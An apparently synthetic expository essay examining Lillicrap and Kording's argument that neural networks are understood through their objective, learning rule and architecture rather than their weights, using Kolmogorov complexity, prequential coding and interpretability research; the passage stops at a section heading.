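# The argument that trained neural networks can be compactly described only by how they were trained

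## Background: training a network and measuring the length of a description

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output. Programmers write a training procedure that gradually adjusts these numbers, using a set of examples, until the outputs are mostly right. The procedure can be short even when the finished network holds millions or billions of numbers. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) used this contrast to argue that people understand such a network better through its training than through its numbers. Judging this argument requires knowing roughly how training works and how to measure the length of a description.

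### How training works

A network consists of units, or neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own set of numbers, called *weights*, adds the results and a constant, called a *bias*, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes, shows that without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers reduces algebraically to a single layer. Researchers often use "weights" for everything that training sets, including the biases. *Activations* are the numbers that the units compute for a particular input, so they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

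Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into four components. The *architecture* is the plan of the network: how many layers and units it has, what connects to what, and which functions the units apply. The *training data* are the examples, often pairs of an input and its right answer. The *objective*, or loss, is a formula that scores how badly the network does on the data. The *learning rule* turns that score into a change of the weights. In its basic form, gradient descent, it fits on one line:

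θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all the weights after t steps and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one for each weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size. Each weight moves against its own slope, so a small enough step lowers the loss. In practice, programmers compute the slopes on a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation than using all of them.

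The usual objective for a network that outputs probabilities is the *cross-entropy loss*, which *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, calls more or less the de facto standard. It is the average, over the examples, of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the network gave to the right answer. The loss on an example is one bit if q is 1/2, three bits if q is 1/8, and zero if q is 1. For a language model, the right answer is the next word, or piece of a word, in a real text.

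In a concrete example of the update, Hanada trains a very small network to compute "exclusive or", a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two inputs feed two hidden ReLU units, which feed one output unit that converts its sum into a probability. The network has nine weights, counting biases. Suppose the first input feeds the two hidden units with weights 0.5 and −0.4, the hidden units feed the output with weights 0.6 and −0.2, and all biases are zero. The training example is the input (1, 0), whose correct output is 1.

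The first hidden unit computes 0.5. The second computes −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output unit's sum is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which the squeezing function turns into a probability of 0.574. The loss is 0.80 bits. To find the slopes, the computer starts at the output and works backwards through the network, a method with the name backpropagation. For this output unit and this loss, the slope at the output is the predicted probability minus the right answer, 0.574 − 1 = −0.426. Multiplying by what lies on each path gives the rest. With a learning rate of 0.5, four of the nine weights change:

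| Weight | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first hidden unit | 0.500 | −0.255 | 0.628 |
| Bias of first hidden unit | 0.000 | −0.255 | 0.128 |
| First hidden unit to output | 0.600 | −0.213 | 0.706 |
| Bias of output unit | 0.000 | −0.426 | 0.213 |

The slopes use natural logarithms, which affects only the unit of the loss. The other five weights don't change because they had no influence on this output, since the second input was 0 and the second hidden unit was inactive. Running the same input through the new weights gives a probability of 0.678 and a loss of 0.56 bits. Training repeats this step many times, using all the examples. Backpropagation makes training practical for large networks. By Hanada's count, a network with a million weights needs one forward and one backward sweep per step, whereas testing each weight separately would take about a million forward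 sweeps.

A computer draws the starting weights from a random-number generator. The *seed* is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed always gives the same draw. The choice of seed can matter a good deal. Hanada trains the exclusive-or network from random weights for 100,000 steps (with a squared-error loss in place of cross-entropy) and gets a good result only about once in three or four attempts, although the code and the four examples are identical each time. In larger systems the seed usually controls the order of the data as well. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study that trained the same small language models from several seeds, uses the term in this broader sense.

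"How a network was trained" can mean two things. The *recipe* is the objective, the learning rule and the architecture. The *complete training specification* adds the data, their order, the settings (such as the learning rate) and the seed, and is enough to regenerate the weights. The people training the network have access to all of this. Simon and colleagues point out that they can record every weight, activation, slope and loss value during training, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than lack of access.

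### How to measure a description

In information theory, a *code* is an agreed way of turning messages into strings of bits so that the receiver can recover them unambiguously. The description length of something is the number of bits it takes in the agreed code. A good code assigns short strings to likely messages and long strings to unlikely ones, and the best length for a message of probability q is −log₂ q bits, to within one bit. This is the cross-entropy formula again, so a network that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki (2026) wrote as OpenAI's chief scientist, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same activity.

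Choosing a code in advance raises an awkward question, since a string that is long in one code may be short in another. Kolmogorov complexity answers it by letting any computer program count as a description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { length of p : program p prints x and halts }

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which a one-line loop can print. A program in one language can run in another with the help of a translator, so switching languages changes K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, by at most the length of the translator, whatever x is. That constant can dominate K(x) for very short strings, but it hardly matters for the weights of a large network.

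Compare two tables with 100 rows and 100 columns. In the first, the entry in row i and column j is i + j, with i and j running from 0 to 99. Written out entry by entry at eight bits each, it takes 80,000 bits. But this line of Python prints the whole table:

`for i in range(100):print(*[i+j for j in range(100)])`

That is 53 characters, or 424 bits at eight bits a character. The second table holds 10,000 random digits, each drawn independently from 0 to 9. Each digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the table takes about 33,000 bits, and a cleverer format won't help. There are fewer than 2^m bit strings shorter than m bits, so fewer than 2^m tables can have a description that short. Since there are 10^10,000 possible tables, or about 2^33,219, fewer than one in a million can be described in even 20 fewer bits.

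The counting argument shows that nearly all tables lack a short description, but it doesn't identify which ones. The first 10,000 digits of π look as patternless as the random table, yet a short program prints them. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Finding a shorter program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length, but it is much harder to prove that K(x) is above a given value. Gregory Chaitin showed that any given formal system has a limit, and that the system cannot prove that any particular string is more complex than that limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, whereas the largest AI models hold terabytes. If a long search finds no short program that prints a network's weights, that is some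 evidence that none exists, but it cannot prove it.

The descriptions so far have been *lossless*, meaning the receiver gets back exactly the original. With a *lossy* description, the receiver gets back something close to it. Suppose 100 random entries in the addition table are misprinted. The one-line rule still matches 99% of the entries, so it is a lossy description of the misprinted table in 424 bits. A lossless description must also include a list of the misprints. Each misprint takes 14 bits to locate among the 10,000 entries and 8 bits for the wrong value, so the list takes 2,200 bits and the whole description about 2,600, still far below the 80,000 bits needed to write out the table.

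Rule plus exceptions is a simple case of a *two-part code*. The sender first transmits a model H, at a cost of L(H) bits, and then transmits the data x in a code built from that model, at a cost of −log₂ P(x | H) bits. The best model is the one with the smallest sum:

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

A richer model shortens the total description only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. For the table with misprints, the rule captures almost all the regularity and the list records all the misprints. For the random digits, no model improves on "all digits equally likely", so the second part takes the full 33,000 bits.

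*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same scheme for neural networks. Alice and Bob have the same set of pictures, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. She sends the weights of a network, then the labels in a code based on the network's predictions. The length of the encoded labels is the cross-entropy loss summed over the pictures. The length of the encoded weights depends on how precisely she states each one. More decimal places take more bits, but using fewer may make the predictions less accurate.

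It also matters what is being described. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have used "compression" both for weights and for the representations a network forms of its inputs, and have mostly studied the two separately. There are at least four possible descriptions of the exclusive-or network. One could give the training program and its seed, which regenerate the nine weights; the nine weights themselves; the function, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1; or what happened on a single input, such as (1, 0), where the first hidden unit was active and the second was not. All four are short for this network, but they may not all be short for a network with billions of weights.

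### Features, circuits and superposition

Explaining how a network reaches its answers requires a description in terms of meaningful parts. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that looks for such parts in the weights and activations of trained networks. Single neurons are poor candidates because they often respond to several different kinds of thing, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field. Many researchers work with features instead. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a sentence is in French. It usually corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a fixed weighting of many neurons. If a feature's direction were 0.6 of one neuron and 0.8 of another, activations of 3 and 1 would express it with strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

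A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Hanada builds one by hand for exclusive-or out of three units that output either 0 or 1. The first outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. The second outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The third outputs 1 only if the first two both do. Each unit has two weights and a bias, so the circuit has nine numbers, as many as the network that learned the function by gradient descent. In the hand-built circuit, every number belongs to a part with a name and a specific function. Gradient descent need not produce such parts, and whether it tends to is an empirical question.

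In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two each read as −0.5, and a ReLU sets both to zero. When two features are active at once, they interfere, and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active at once. A network that uses superposition can have many more features than neurons, and individual neurons need not represent anything in particular.

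### Short, readable and quick to use

Kolmogorov complexity counts only the bits of the program, not how long it runs or whether a person can follow it, so a short description can still be hard to read or slow to use. A reader can find 47 + 38 in the printed addition table at a glance, but the table is nearly two hundred times longer than the program that prints it. A compressed computer file is shorter than the original and unpacks in a moment, but nobody can read it. Lillicrap and Kording stress that humans likewise still cannot understand the neural networks that engineers have compressed.

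AlphaZero is a striking example of how a short description can be slow to use. The program learned to play board games at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without any human games. Finzi and colleagues observe that the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, while the resulting networks are large. The weights therefore contain very little information by Kolmogorov's measure, since a short program (the rules, the algorithm and a seed) would print them. But someone who had only that program would have to repeat the entire training run to find out what AlphaZero would play in a given position.

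## The argument, premise by premise

Lillicrap and Kording wrote for neuroscientists, and they chose artificial networks as a test case because researchers can inspect every part of them. Even so, the two authors report, neither they nor anyone they know can say how a trained network tells a cat from a dog or why it prefers one Go move to another. The code that trains the network fits on a few screens, and students learn to understand it in an ordinary course. The argument that starts from this contrast has four premises:

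1. Meaningful understanding of a system requires a compact description of it.
2. Competent performance in a complicated world requires a great deal of knowledge about that world.
3. Most of this knowledge is incompressible, and in a trained network it sits in the weights.
4. The code that trains the network is compact.

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people should try to understand a neural network through its objective, learning rule and architecture rather than its trained weights. They expect the same to hold for brains, where anatomy, development and the rules by which connections change take the place of the training code.

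### Why understanding might require compactness

The paper offers little argument for the first premise. It reports that people who build networks feel that a description of a few pages gives them leverage, because someone who understands it can produce variants and apply them to new problems. The authors write that compactness is necessary "at least so far", and allow that humans or other intelligent beings might learn to reason about systems that have no compact description.

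*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a more precise version by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. On his account, a person understands something better if they can generate more information about it from less memorised material. Someone who knows that each entry in an addition table is the row number plus the column number understands the table better than someone who has memorised all 10,000 entries. According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a growing number of computer scientists hold that understanding is compression.

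On Wilkenfeld's account, understanding comes in degrees and is always of a particular target, so a short description that covers part of what a network does would count as some understanding of that network. Lillicrap and Kording ask for much more. They imagine an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, which they would call useful if it let programmers write a strong image recogniser or Go player without any training. This is a high standard, since a physiologist can explain how a kidney filters blood without being able to build one.

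Kording had discussed other standards two years earlier in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017). One, from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, is whether a person can fix a broken system. Another is whether someone can describe one part so accurately that a synthetic replacement would do its job. The paper also cites David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. Someone could meet any of these standards for part of a network without being able to write the whole network by hand.

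### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording introduce compressibility with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording say that unbeatable play takes more rules than anyone could know, and that the rules have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

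When the value of rules has a heavy tail, a short list of the best ones leaves out much of the total value. Suppose a game has a million rules, and the value of each is proportional to one divided by its rank, so that the tenth rule is worth a tenth of the first. The ten best rules then supply only about 20% of the total value, and the best thousand about 52%. If each rule were instead worth half as much as the one before it, the first three would supply 87.5%, so a short book could teach nearly everything.

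According to the argument, Go is difficult partly because the number of possible games exceeds 10^(10^48). Counting only reasonably probable games, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, gives 10^1,600. A piece of knowledge that rules out half of these still leaves 5 × 10^1,599, so on this view it is essentially useless.

But the number of possible games is a poor guide to the length of the rules for playing well. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With ten heaps of 200 objects, there are more than 10^1,900 possible games, even if players take only one object at a time. Yet in 1901 Charles Bouton published a complete winning strategy that fits in a sentence: the player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and tries to leave an even number of 1s in every column.

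Perfect play in Go has a short description if speed doesn't matter. A short program could try every continuation to the end of the game and choose the best move, but it would never finish in practice. Lillicrap and Kording avoid this objection by speaking of the "instantaneous valuation" of a position. They claim that nobody knows a description of good play that is both short and quick to use. Their best evidence is that people have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, largely without success.

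### Balloons and other peculiarities

The second and third premises depend on the idea that the world is full of arbitrary detail. The paper's example is balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from one another or from any general principle, and people probably aren't born knowing them. The paper cites an estimate that people can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and suggests that a person may know megabytes of information about each. Knowing one's own language seems to take more than another megabyte.

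They apply this claim to only some of what a brain does. When the head turns, a reflex moves the eyes the other way to keep the gaze steady, and a simple model describes the reflex well because the problem is simple. Image recognition is at the other extreme, and they think communicating a working model of it is "presumably hopeless".

They add that systems with broad abilities, such as humans, who can both play Go and recognise objects, should be harder to compress than specialised ones. This step is sound in a limited sense. A complete description of a system that does both must describe how to do each, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the harder skill alone. But if the skills share parts, it may still be much shorter than the two separate descriptions together.

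The link between prediction and compression gives a further reason to expect the weights to resist compression. *Why We Care About Understanding* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a leading figure in the development of today's models, as saying that a network that compresses its data really well must extract "all the hidden secrets" in it. Once a program has removed all the regularity from a file, what remains looks random and can't shrink further. If training compressed the data perfectly, the same would be true of the weights. Real training falls short of this, and engineers can shrink most networks considerably.

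The third premise combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that the facts in the weights have no short summary, which the balloon example makes plausible. The second is that the network's way of storing and using those facts has no short summary either. The balloon example has no bearing on this second claim, because a person could know thousands of unrelated facts about objects and retrieve them all in the same way.

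### What the compact recipe leaves out

The fourth premise looks the safest. Lillicrap and Kording point to the papers that introduced AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo, a Go program. Both papers document the architecture, loss function and learning rule in equations that people can follow. Other researchers can use these descriptions to train working networks and try out changes. Lillicrap and Kording contrast this with giving a trained image classifier to someone who has no idea how the learning worked. That person could use it for the task it already does, but would know little about how to build a better one.

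For the brain, they look for the compact part in the genome, which by their count holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. They expect the relevant part to be far smaller, because the genome is highly redundant and acts through only some 20,000 genes, most of which presumably have nothing specific to do with the brain. This further reduction matters because the upper limit alone doesn't show that the inherited part is smaller than the learned part. If people know one megabyte about each of 30,000 categories, the total is 30 gigabytes, or 40 times the limit, but at one kilobyte each it is 30 megabytes, or 4% of the limit.

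A larger gap in the premise concerns the training data. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, describes the recipe view sympathetically but calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact". She asks whether a description of how vision works must include all of ImageNet, which has over a million pictures, or whether a smaller set of statistics could replace it. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge the problem. They say that the recipe consists of compact principles plus pointers to data, and that reading the pictures and labels aloud to someone would not give that person a meaningful grasp of the whole. Their compact description therefore covers how to turn data into a network, but it doesn't specify a particular network without the data.

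### None known, or none possible

The claim that nobody knows a compact description of how a large trained network works is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that no such description exists. The weaker claim was plainly true in 2019 for networks such as AlexNet, and it supports practical advice about where to look first. Only the stronger claim would justify giving up on studying trained networks.

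Lillicrap and Kording mostly make the weak claim. They write that a compact description may turn up "one day", and that "for the moment" people understand networks best through development and learning. They qualify their conclusion about neuroscience in a similar way. In places they lean towards the strong claim, as when they expect broadly intelligent systems to be "hard (or impossible)" to compress. But they end the paper with several possibilities and don't choose among them. People may come to understand a network trained on ImageNet, just as they have done other things that once seemed impossible. Such understanding may be impossible, in which case Lillicrap and Kording would like researchers to look for a proof. Or it may be beyond humans but possible for future machines. They also suggest that brains could be easier to understand than artificial networks, for instance if brains are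 more modular.

Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, describe how other writers extend the argument by comparing training with evolution. Both are blind searches that yield working solutions, and neither favours solutions that people can interpret. These writers conclude that neural systems are fundamentally uninterpretable and that structured theories of perception and thought are "just so stories". Such searches can still find interpretable solutions, however, so this conclusion needs evidence about the solutions themselves.

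The opposite view also lacks a proof. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) conjectures that most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system is understandable to humans, a view that interpretability researchers usually leave unstated. The intuition is that the regularities a model exploits to solve a task often match the concepts people use to understand it. None of the paper's formal results depend on the conjecture.

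The main support for the strong claim in 2019 was that existing methods had failed. Researchers had removed units from networks, searched for pictures that fool them and drawn images that excite particular units. Lillicrap and Kording say that no one familiar with this work would say it had produced a good understanding of AlexNet, AlphaGo or the language model GPT-2. Kording's earlier experiment with Jonas shows that such a failure can prove little.

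Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor in the Apple I and other early computers, treating its transistors as if they were neurons. Another team had already photographed a virtually identical chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a computer could simulate it exactly while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

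First they removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 were necessary for only one or two of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding bits, that one game happens to use while it starts and another does not, so the result is not evidence that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

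Next they compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors tracked it closely, but none of the five shown in the paper was directly related to brightness. They then reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns over time. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those are real parts of the design, but finding them gave little idea of how the chip computes.

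Yet the 6502 does have a compact description, which engineering students learn. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on a few stored numbers and moves on to the next. Each part can be described in terms of smaller parts, down to single transistors. The methods missed all this in a system of 3,510 transistors, so their failure on a network with millions of weights is weak evidence that the network has no such description. The chip doesn't show that trained networks have one, either, because a small team of engineers designed it out of separate modules, and nothing requires gradient descent to build a network that way.

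Lillicrap and Kording also cite a mathematical reason for pessimism. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, considers an experimenter who can silence or stimulate any neurons in an animal and observe whether a certain behaviour still occurs. A set of neurons is sufficient for the behaviour if it still occurs when the experimenter silences all the other neurons. The experimenter might want to find the smallest sufficient set, or a set of a given size that is necessary for the behaviour.

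Ramaswamy proves that, even with a complete wiring diagram, no efficient method can always answer such questions unless P = NP. That would mean every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. He states the result as a need for exponentially many experiments, but assuming that P and NP differ rules out only methods whose running time grows as a polynomial in the number of neurons. Ruling out everything short of exponential growth requires a stronger assumption. The practical limit for real animals is far tighter, because most species of interest have more neurons than seconds in their lifespan. An experimenter who ran one test a second could not test every neuron once in an animal's lifetime.

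This last limit doesn't apply to artificial networks, which researchers can copy and test in parallel for as long as they like. Ramaswamy emphasises that the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that some circuits are this hard to analyse, though he notes that the hard ones look rather simple. The theorem also concerns the difficulty of finding a description, so the smallest sufficient circuit in a network might be tiny and still be impractical to find.

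### From no working model to no useful account

Even if the strong claim is true, studying trained weights may not be pointless. Lillicrap and Kording come closest to this question when they discuss gases. Nobody could list the state of every atom in a gas, but physicists can make accurate predictions about the gas from a few variables, such as temperature and pressure. Many neuroscientists hope for a similar middle level of description for the brain.

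Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison is misleading. The atoms in a gas are alike, interchangeable, and have short memories, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. The same reasoning applies to artificial networks, where each unit has its own weights, which depend on the whole course of training.

At the middle level of description, the authors rule out only a compact model that actually performs the task in a domain where the world itself has no compact description. They grant that a lossy model of, say, eye movements might make useful predictions. Temperature is similarly useful even though it doesn't reveal the position of a single atom.

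A telephone directory illustrates the difference. Suppose it lists 100,000 people with random seven-digit numbers. The numbers take about 2.3 million bits, and no better format will reduce that. But one sentence explains how the directory works: the names are in alphabetical order, and each person's number is beside the name. Someone who knows this can explain how the directory gives a number for any name and where to correct a mistake. As a two-part code, the directory has a short model and a long list of remaining data. We have to examine trained networks to find out whether they also combine a short method with a long store of facts, because the premises about knowledge don't settle it.

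The best reason to distrust partial accounts is that they may fail in the cases that matter. The AI Frontiers commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) restates the compression argument for recent models. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation that a person can keep in mind has to fit in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the weights would have to be compressed more than a billionfold. If that were possible, according to the commentary, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. A summary can capture a model's main features, but it loses rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie in those cases.

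This objection is serious against any account that claims to cover a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker against longer accounts with several levels. No one explains a microprocessor in a paragraph either, but engineers understand it because they can work on one part at a time. An explanation of a single mechanism, or of the model's answer to a single input, also has to cover far less than the full terabytes.

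AI Frontiers also starts from the claim that weights are incompressible, but it recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracing molecules. This is close to the middle-level description that Lillicrap and Kording doubted when they discussed gases. The claim alone is therefore not enough to show that researchers should focus on the training recipe. That also requires evidence that knowing the recipe answers the questions people have about a network.

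### What the recipe is supposed to explain

*A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), which Kording also co-wrote, turns the argument into a research programme. It proposes that neuroscientists characterise a brain circuit by its objective, learning rule and architecture, the same three things that engineers specify when they design an artificial network. Such a description summarises what makes a computation learnable, but not how the trained system performs it.

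Lindsay reviews an experiment that shows the sort of explanation this can yield. In primates, cells in the eye and in the first relay station behind it respond to spots of light or dark, and cells that prefer edges at a particular angle become dominant only in the visual cortex. Artificial networks usually develop edge detectors in their first layer. When researchers restricted the connections leaving a network's early layers, much as the optic nerve restricts those leaving the eye, the network developed spot detectors in its early layers and edge detectors in later ones. The narrowness of the optic nerve may therefore be why primate vision has this order. The finding explains why certain detectors arise, but not how the network then uses them to recognise a face.

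Nayebi (2022), in *A Goal-Driven Approach to Systems Neuroscience*, follows a similar programme but counts the data as a fourth component. He points out that a network trained only on pictures of apples would fail to recognise faces, however well the other components were chosen. His results on the visual cortex of mice support this. Using few layers, an objective that requires no labels, and low-resolution pictures brought artificial networks closer to the recorded activity. Resolution is a property of the data, so someone who examined only the objective, learning rule and architecture would miss it. Nayebi argues that each component can be summarised concisely in words, and that together these summaries explain the circuit in terms of the pressures that shaped it.

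Saxe and colleagues are less satisfied with the framework, which they say gives neuroscientists only "the scantiest roadmap", because there are few principles for choosing among the countless possible architectures and learning rules, and it is hard to work out how a design choice affects what a network does. They also worry that adopting the framework would mean discarding decades of knowledge about particular brain circuits.

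Some theorists prefer to study networks simple enough to solve mathematically, such as the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. It can compute only what a single layer could, but its learning is complicated enough to be worth studying, and for some starting weights theorists can calculate exactly how every weight will change. These calculations explain why networks, like children, learn broad distinctions such as animal and plant before finer ones such as rose and daisy, and why they learn in sudden stages. Networks with a single layer of weights reach the same final solution without those stages.

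This result supports Lillicrap and Kording on one point, since nobody could discover the stages by examining only the finished network. It also shows that understanding the training code takes more than reading it. The update rule for a deep linear network fits on one line, but explaining what it does required new mathematics, and the methods apply only to networks far simpler than those in use.

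Kording's emphasis seems to have shifted since 2019, at least for brains. That year, he and Lillicrap advised researchers who map neural wiring to concentrate on large-scale anatomy and recurring patterns, not on which exact neuron connects to which. In a more recent interview on the Juan Benet Podcast, Kording sees the most promise in mapping the brain's individual connections, each in molecular detail, and then using compilers and simulations to work out what they compute. This doesn't retract what he and Lillicrap wrote about artificial networks, because researchers have the complete wiring of those networks from the start. But a compiler translates between a language that people can write and one that a machine can run, so the plan seems to depend on something like the intermediate language that he and Lillicrap said in 2019 nobody could yet offer.

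## What it takes to specify a trained network by its training

A training run is a computation, so a program that carries it out and prints the finished weights is a description of those weights in Kolmogorov's sense. If W is the string of finished weights, its Kolmogorov complexity K(W), the length of the shortest program that prints it, obeys

K(W) ≤ length of the code + length of the data + length of the seed + c

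The code includes the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and the settings. The constant c covers the few instructions that join the parts together, and it is the same for every network. The bound holds only if the training run gives exactly the same result each time. On a large cluster, the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding, so the code must specify that order too.

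Simply listing the weights gives another upper bound on K(W), so it is worth asking which of the two is lower. Consider a language model with 8 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Finished weights, at 16 bits each | 16 gigabytes |
| Training code | some kilobytes |
| Seed | a few bytes |
| Training text, at 4 bytes a token | 60 terabytes |

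The description by training is about 3,750 times as long as the list of weights, and nearly all of it is the training text. Even compressed to 3 bits per token, the text would take up 5.6 terabytes, 350 times as much as the weights. The two descriptions would be equally long only if the text were compressed to less than a hundredth of a bit per token.

The recipe is therefore a short description only if the training data isn't counted as part of it. In information theory, the conditional complexity K(W | D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the weights W when given the training data D. A few screens of code and a seed put a low upper bound on K(W | D), but not on K(W), the length of the shortest program that outputs W without any input. Likewise, a link to the dataset is short but helps only someone who can download the data.

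When a network trains on little or no external data, as AlphaZero did, a description of its training is shorter than a list of its weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model, with billions of weights but only a few training examples. The model must be highly compressible, because someone could send the seed and the examples instead of the weights. Yet its weights typically show no obvious redundancy, such as a large share of zeros.

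### Coding the data with the network in training

*Prequential coding* (short for "predictive sequential") uses the network to compress its training data while it learns from them. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the prequential approach in 1984. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the training data, and both start with the same untrained network P₀, learning rule and seed.

1. Alice codes the first batch of data, Z₀, using the predictions of P₀. This takes log 1/P₀(Z₀) bits, with logarithms to base 2.
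2. Bob decodes the batch. Both of them train their copies of the network on it, and both now have the same network, P₁.
3. Alice codes the next batch, Z₁, using P₁, and they continue in this way to the last batch.

After M batches, Bob has all the data and an exact copy of the final network P_M, although Alice never sent him a single weight. The message has a total length of

L(Z, P_M) = Σ log 1/P_i(Z_i), summed over i from 0 to M − 1

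Each term is the cross-entropy loss on a batch that the network has not yet trained on, so the total is the area under the loss curve. It covers the data and the network together. To estimate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the bits that the same data would take if Bob already had the final network:

|P_preq| ≈ Σ ( log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i) )

Suppose a network trains on five successive batches of 1,000 tokens, with losses of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits per token, and the final network would need 3 bits per token for all five. The message takes 26,000 bits. The data would take 15,000 bits given the final network, so the network has absorbed an estimated 11,000 bits. If the data were random digits, the loss would never fall and the estimate would stay near zero, however many digits there were. If the data were very repetitive, the loss would fall almost at once, so the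 estimate would again be small.

In an early application of prequential coding, *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) encoded the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The 50,000 labels take 166,000 bits uncompressed. The weights of one accurate classifier took 428 million bits at full precision, and still more than 14 million after another team compressed them. Prequential coding conveyed all the labels, and with them a network that was right on 93% of new pictures, in 45,300 bits. Bob already had the pictures, however, so this description too works only for someone who holds most of the data.

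Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the subtraction isn't rigorous. It relies on an identity called the symmetry of information, by which the complexity of the data and network together equals the complexity of the network plus that of the data given the network, apart from small terms. First, a working code gives only an upper limit on each complexity, and subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't necessarily give an upper limit on the difference. In the example, the true values might be 24,000 and 10,000 bits, which would leave 14,000 for the network instead of 11,000. Second, the identity doesn't hold for programs with a time limit. Even with exact values, it would show only that some program of that length prints the network, and that program might run far longer than the original training.

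Yang and colleagues prove something narrower about the same difference, which they call the *prequential regret*. In their setting Bob has the pictures, X, and Alice sends the labels. L_preq is the length of her message, and L̂ is the length of the labels in a code based on the final network. If the training procedure is deterministic, the average regret satisfies

E[L_preq − L̂] ≥ H(θ | X)

θ stands for the trained weights, and H(θ | X) is the average number of bits needed to state them in the best code for someone who knows the pictures and how likely the procedure is to produce each possible set of weights as the labels vary. If some randomness remains in the training, the right-hand side becomes the amount of information that the weights carry about the labels. So on average, the regret is at least as large as an actual description length for the weights. Blier and Ollivier had assumed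 this without proof. But nobody can write down that code for a deep network, because nobody can calculate the probabilities it needs.

The theorem also requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could by working backwards from the weights. This condition fails if the network fits the labels badly, or if it memorises them so thoroughly that the weights almost identify them. Yang and colleagues can't check the condition directly, so they tested a consequence. They prove that a small regret limits how much worse a network does on new pictures than on its training pictures, and across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with that gap. This is good evidence that the regret tracks complexity, though it can't show that the condition holds for any particular network. Of 99 networks trained on a harder set of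 pictures, three had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any length. All three had fitted even their training pictures badly.

### Leaving out the randomness of the data

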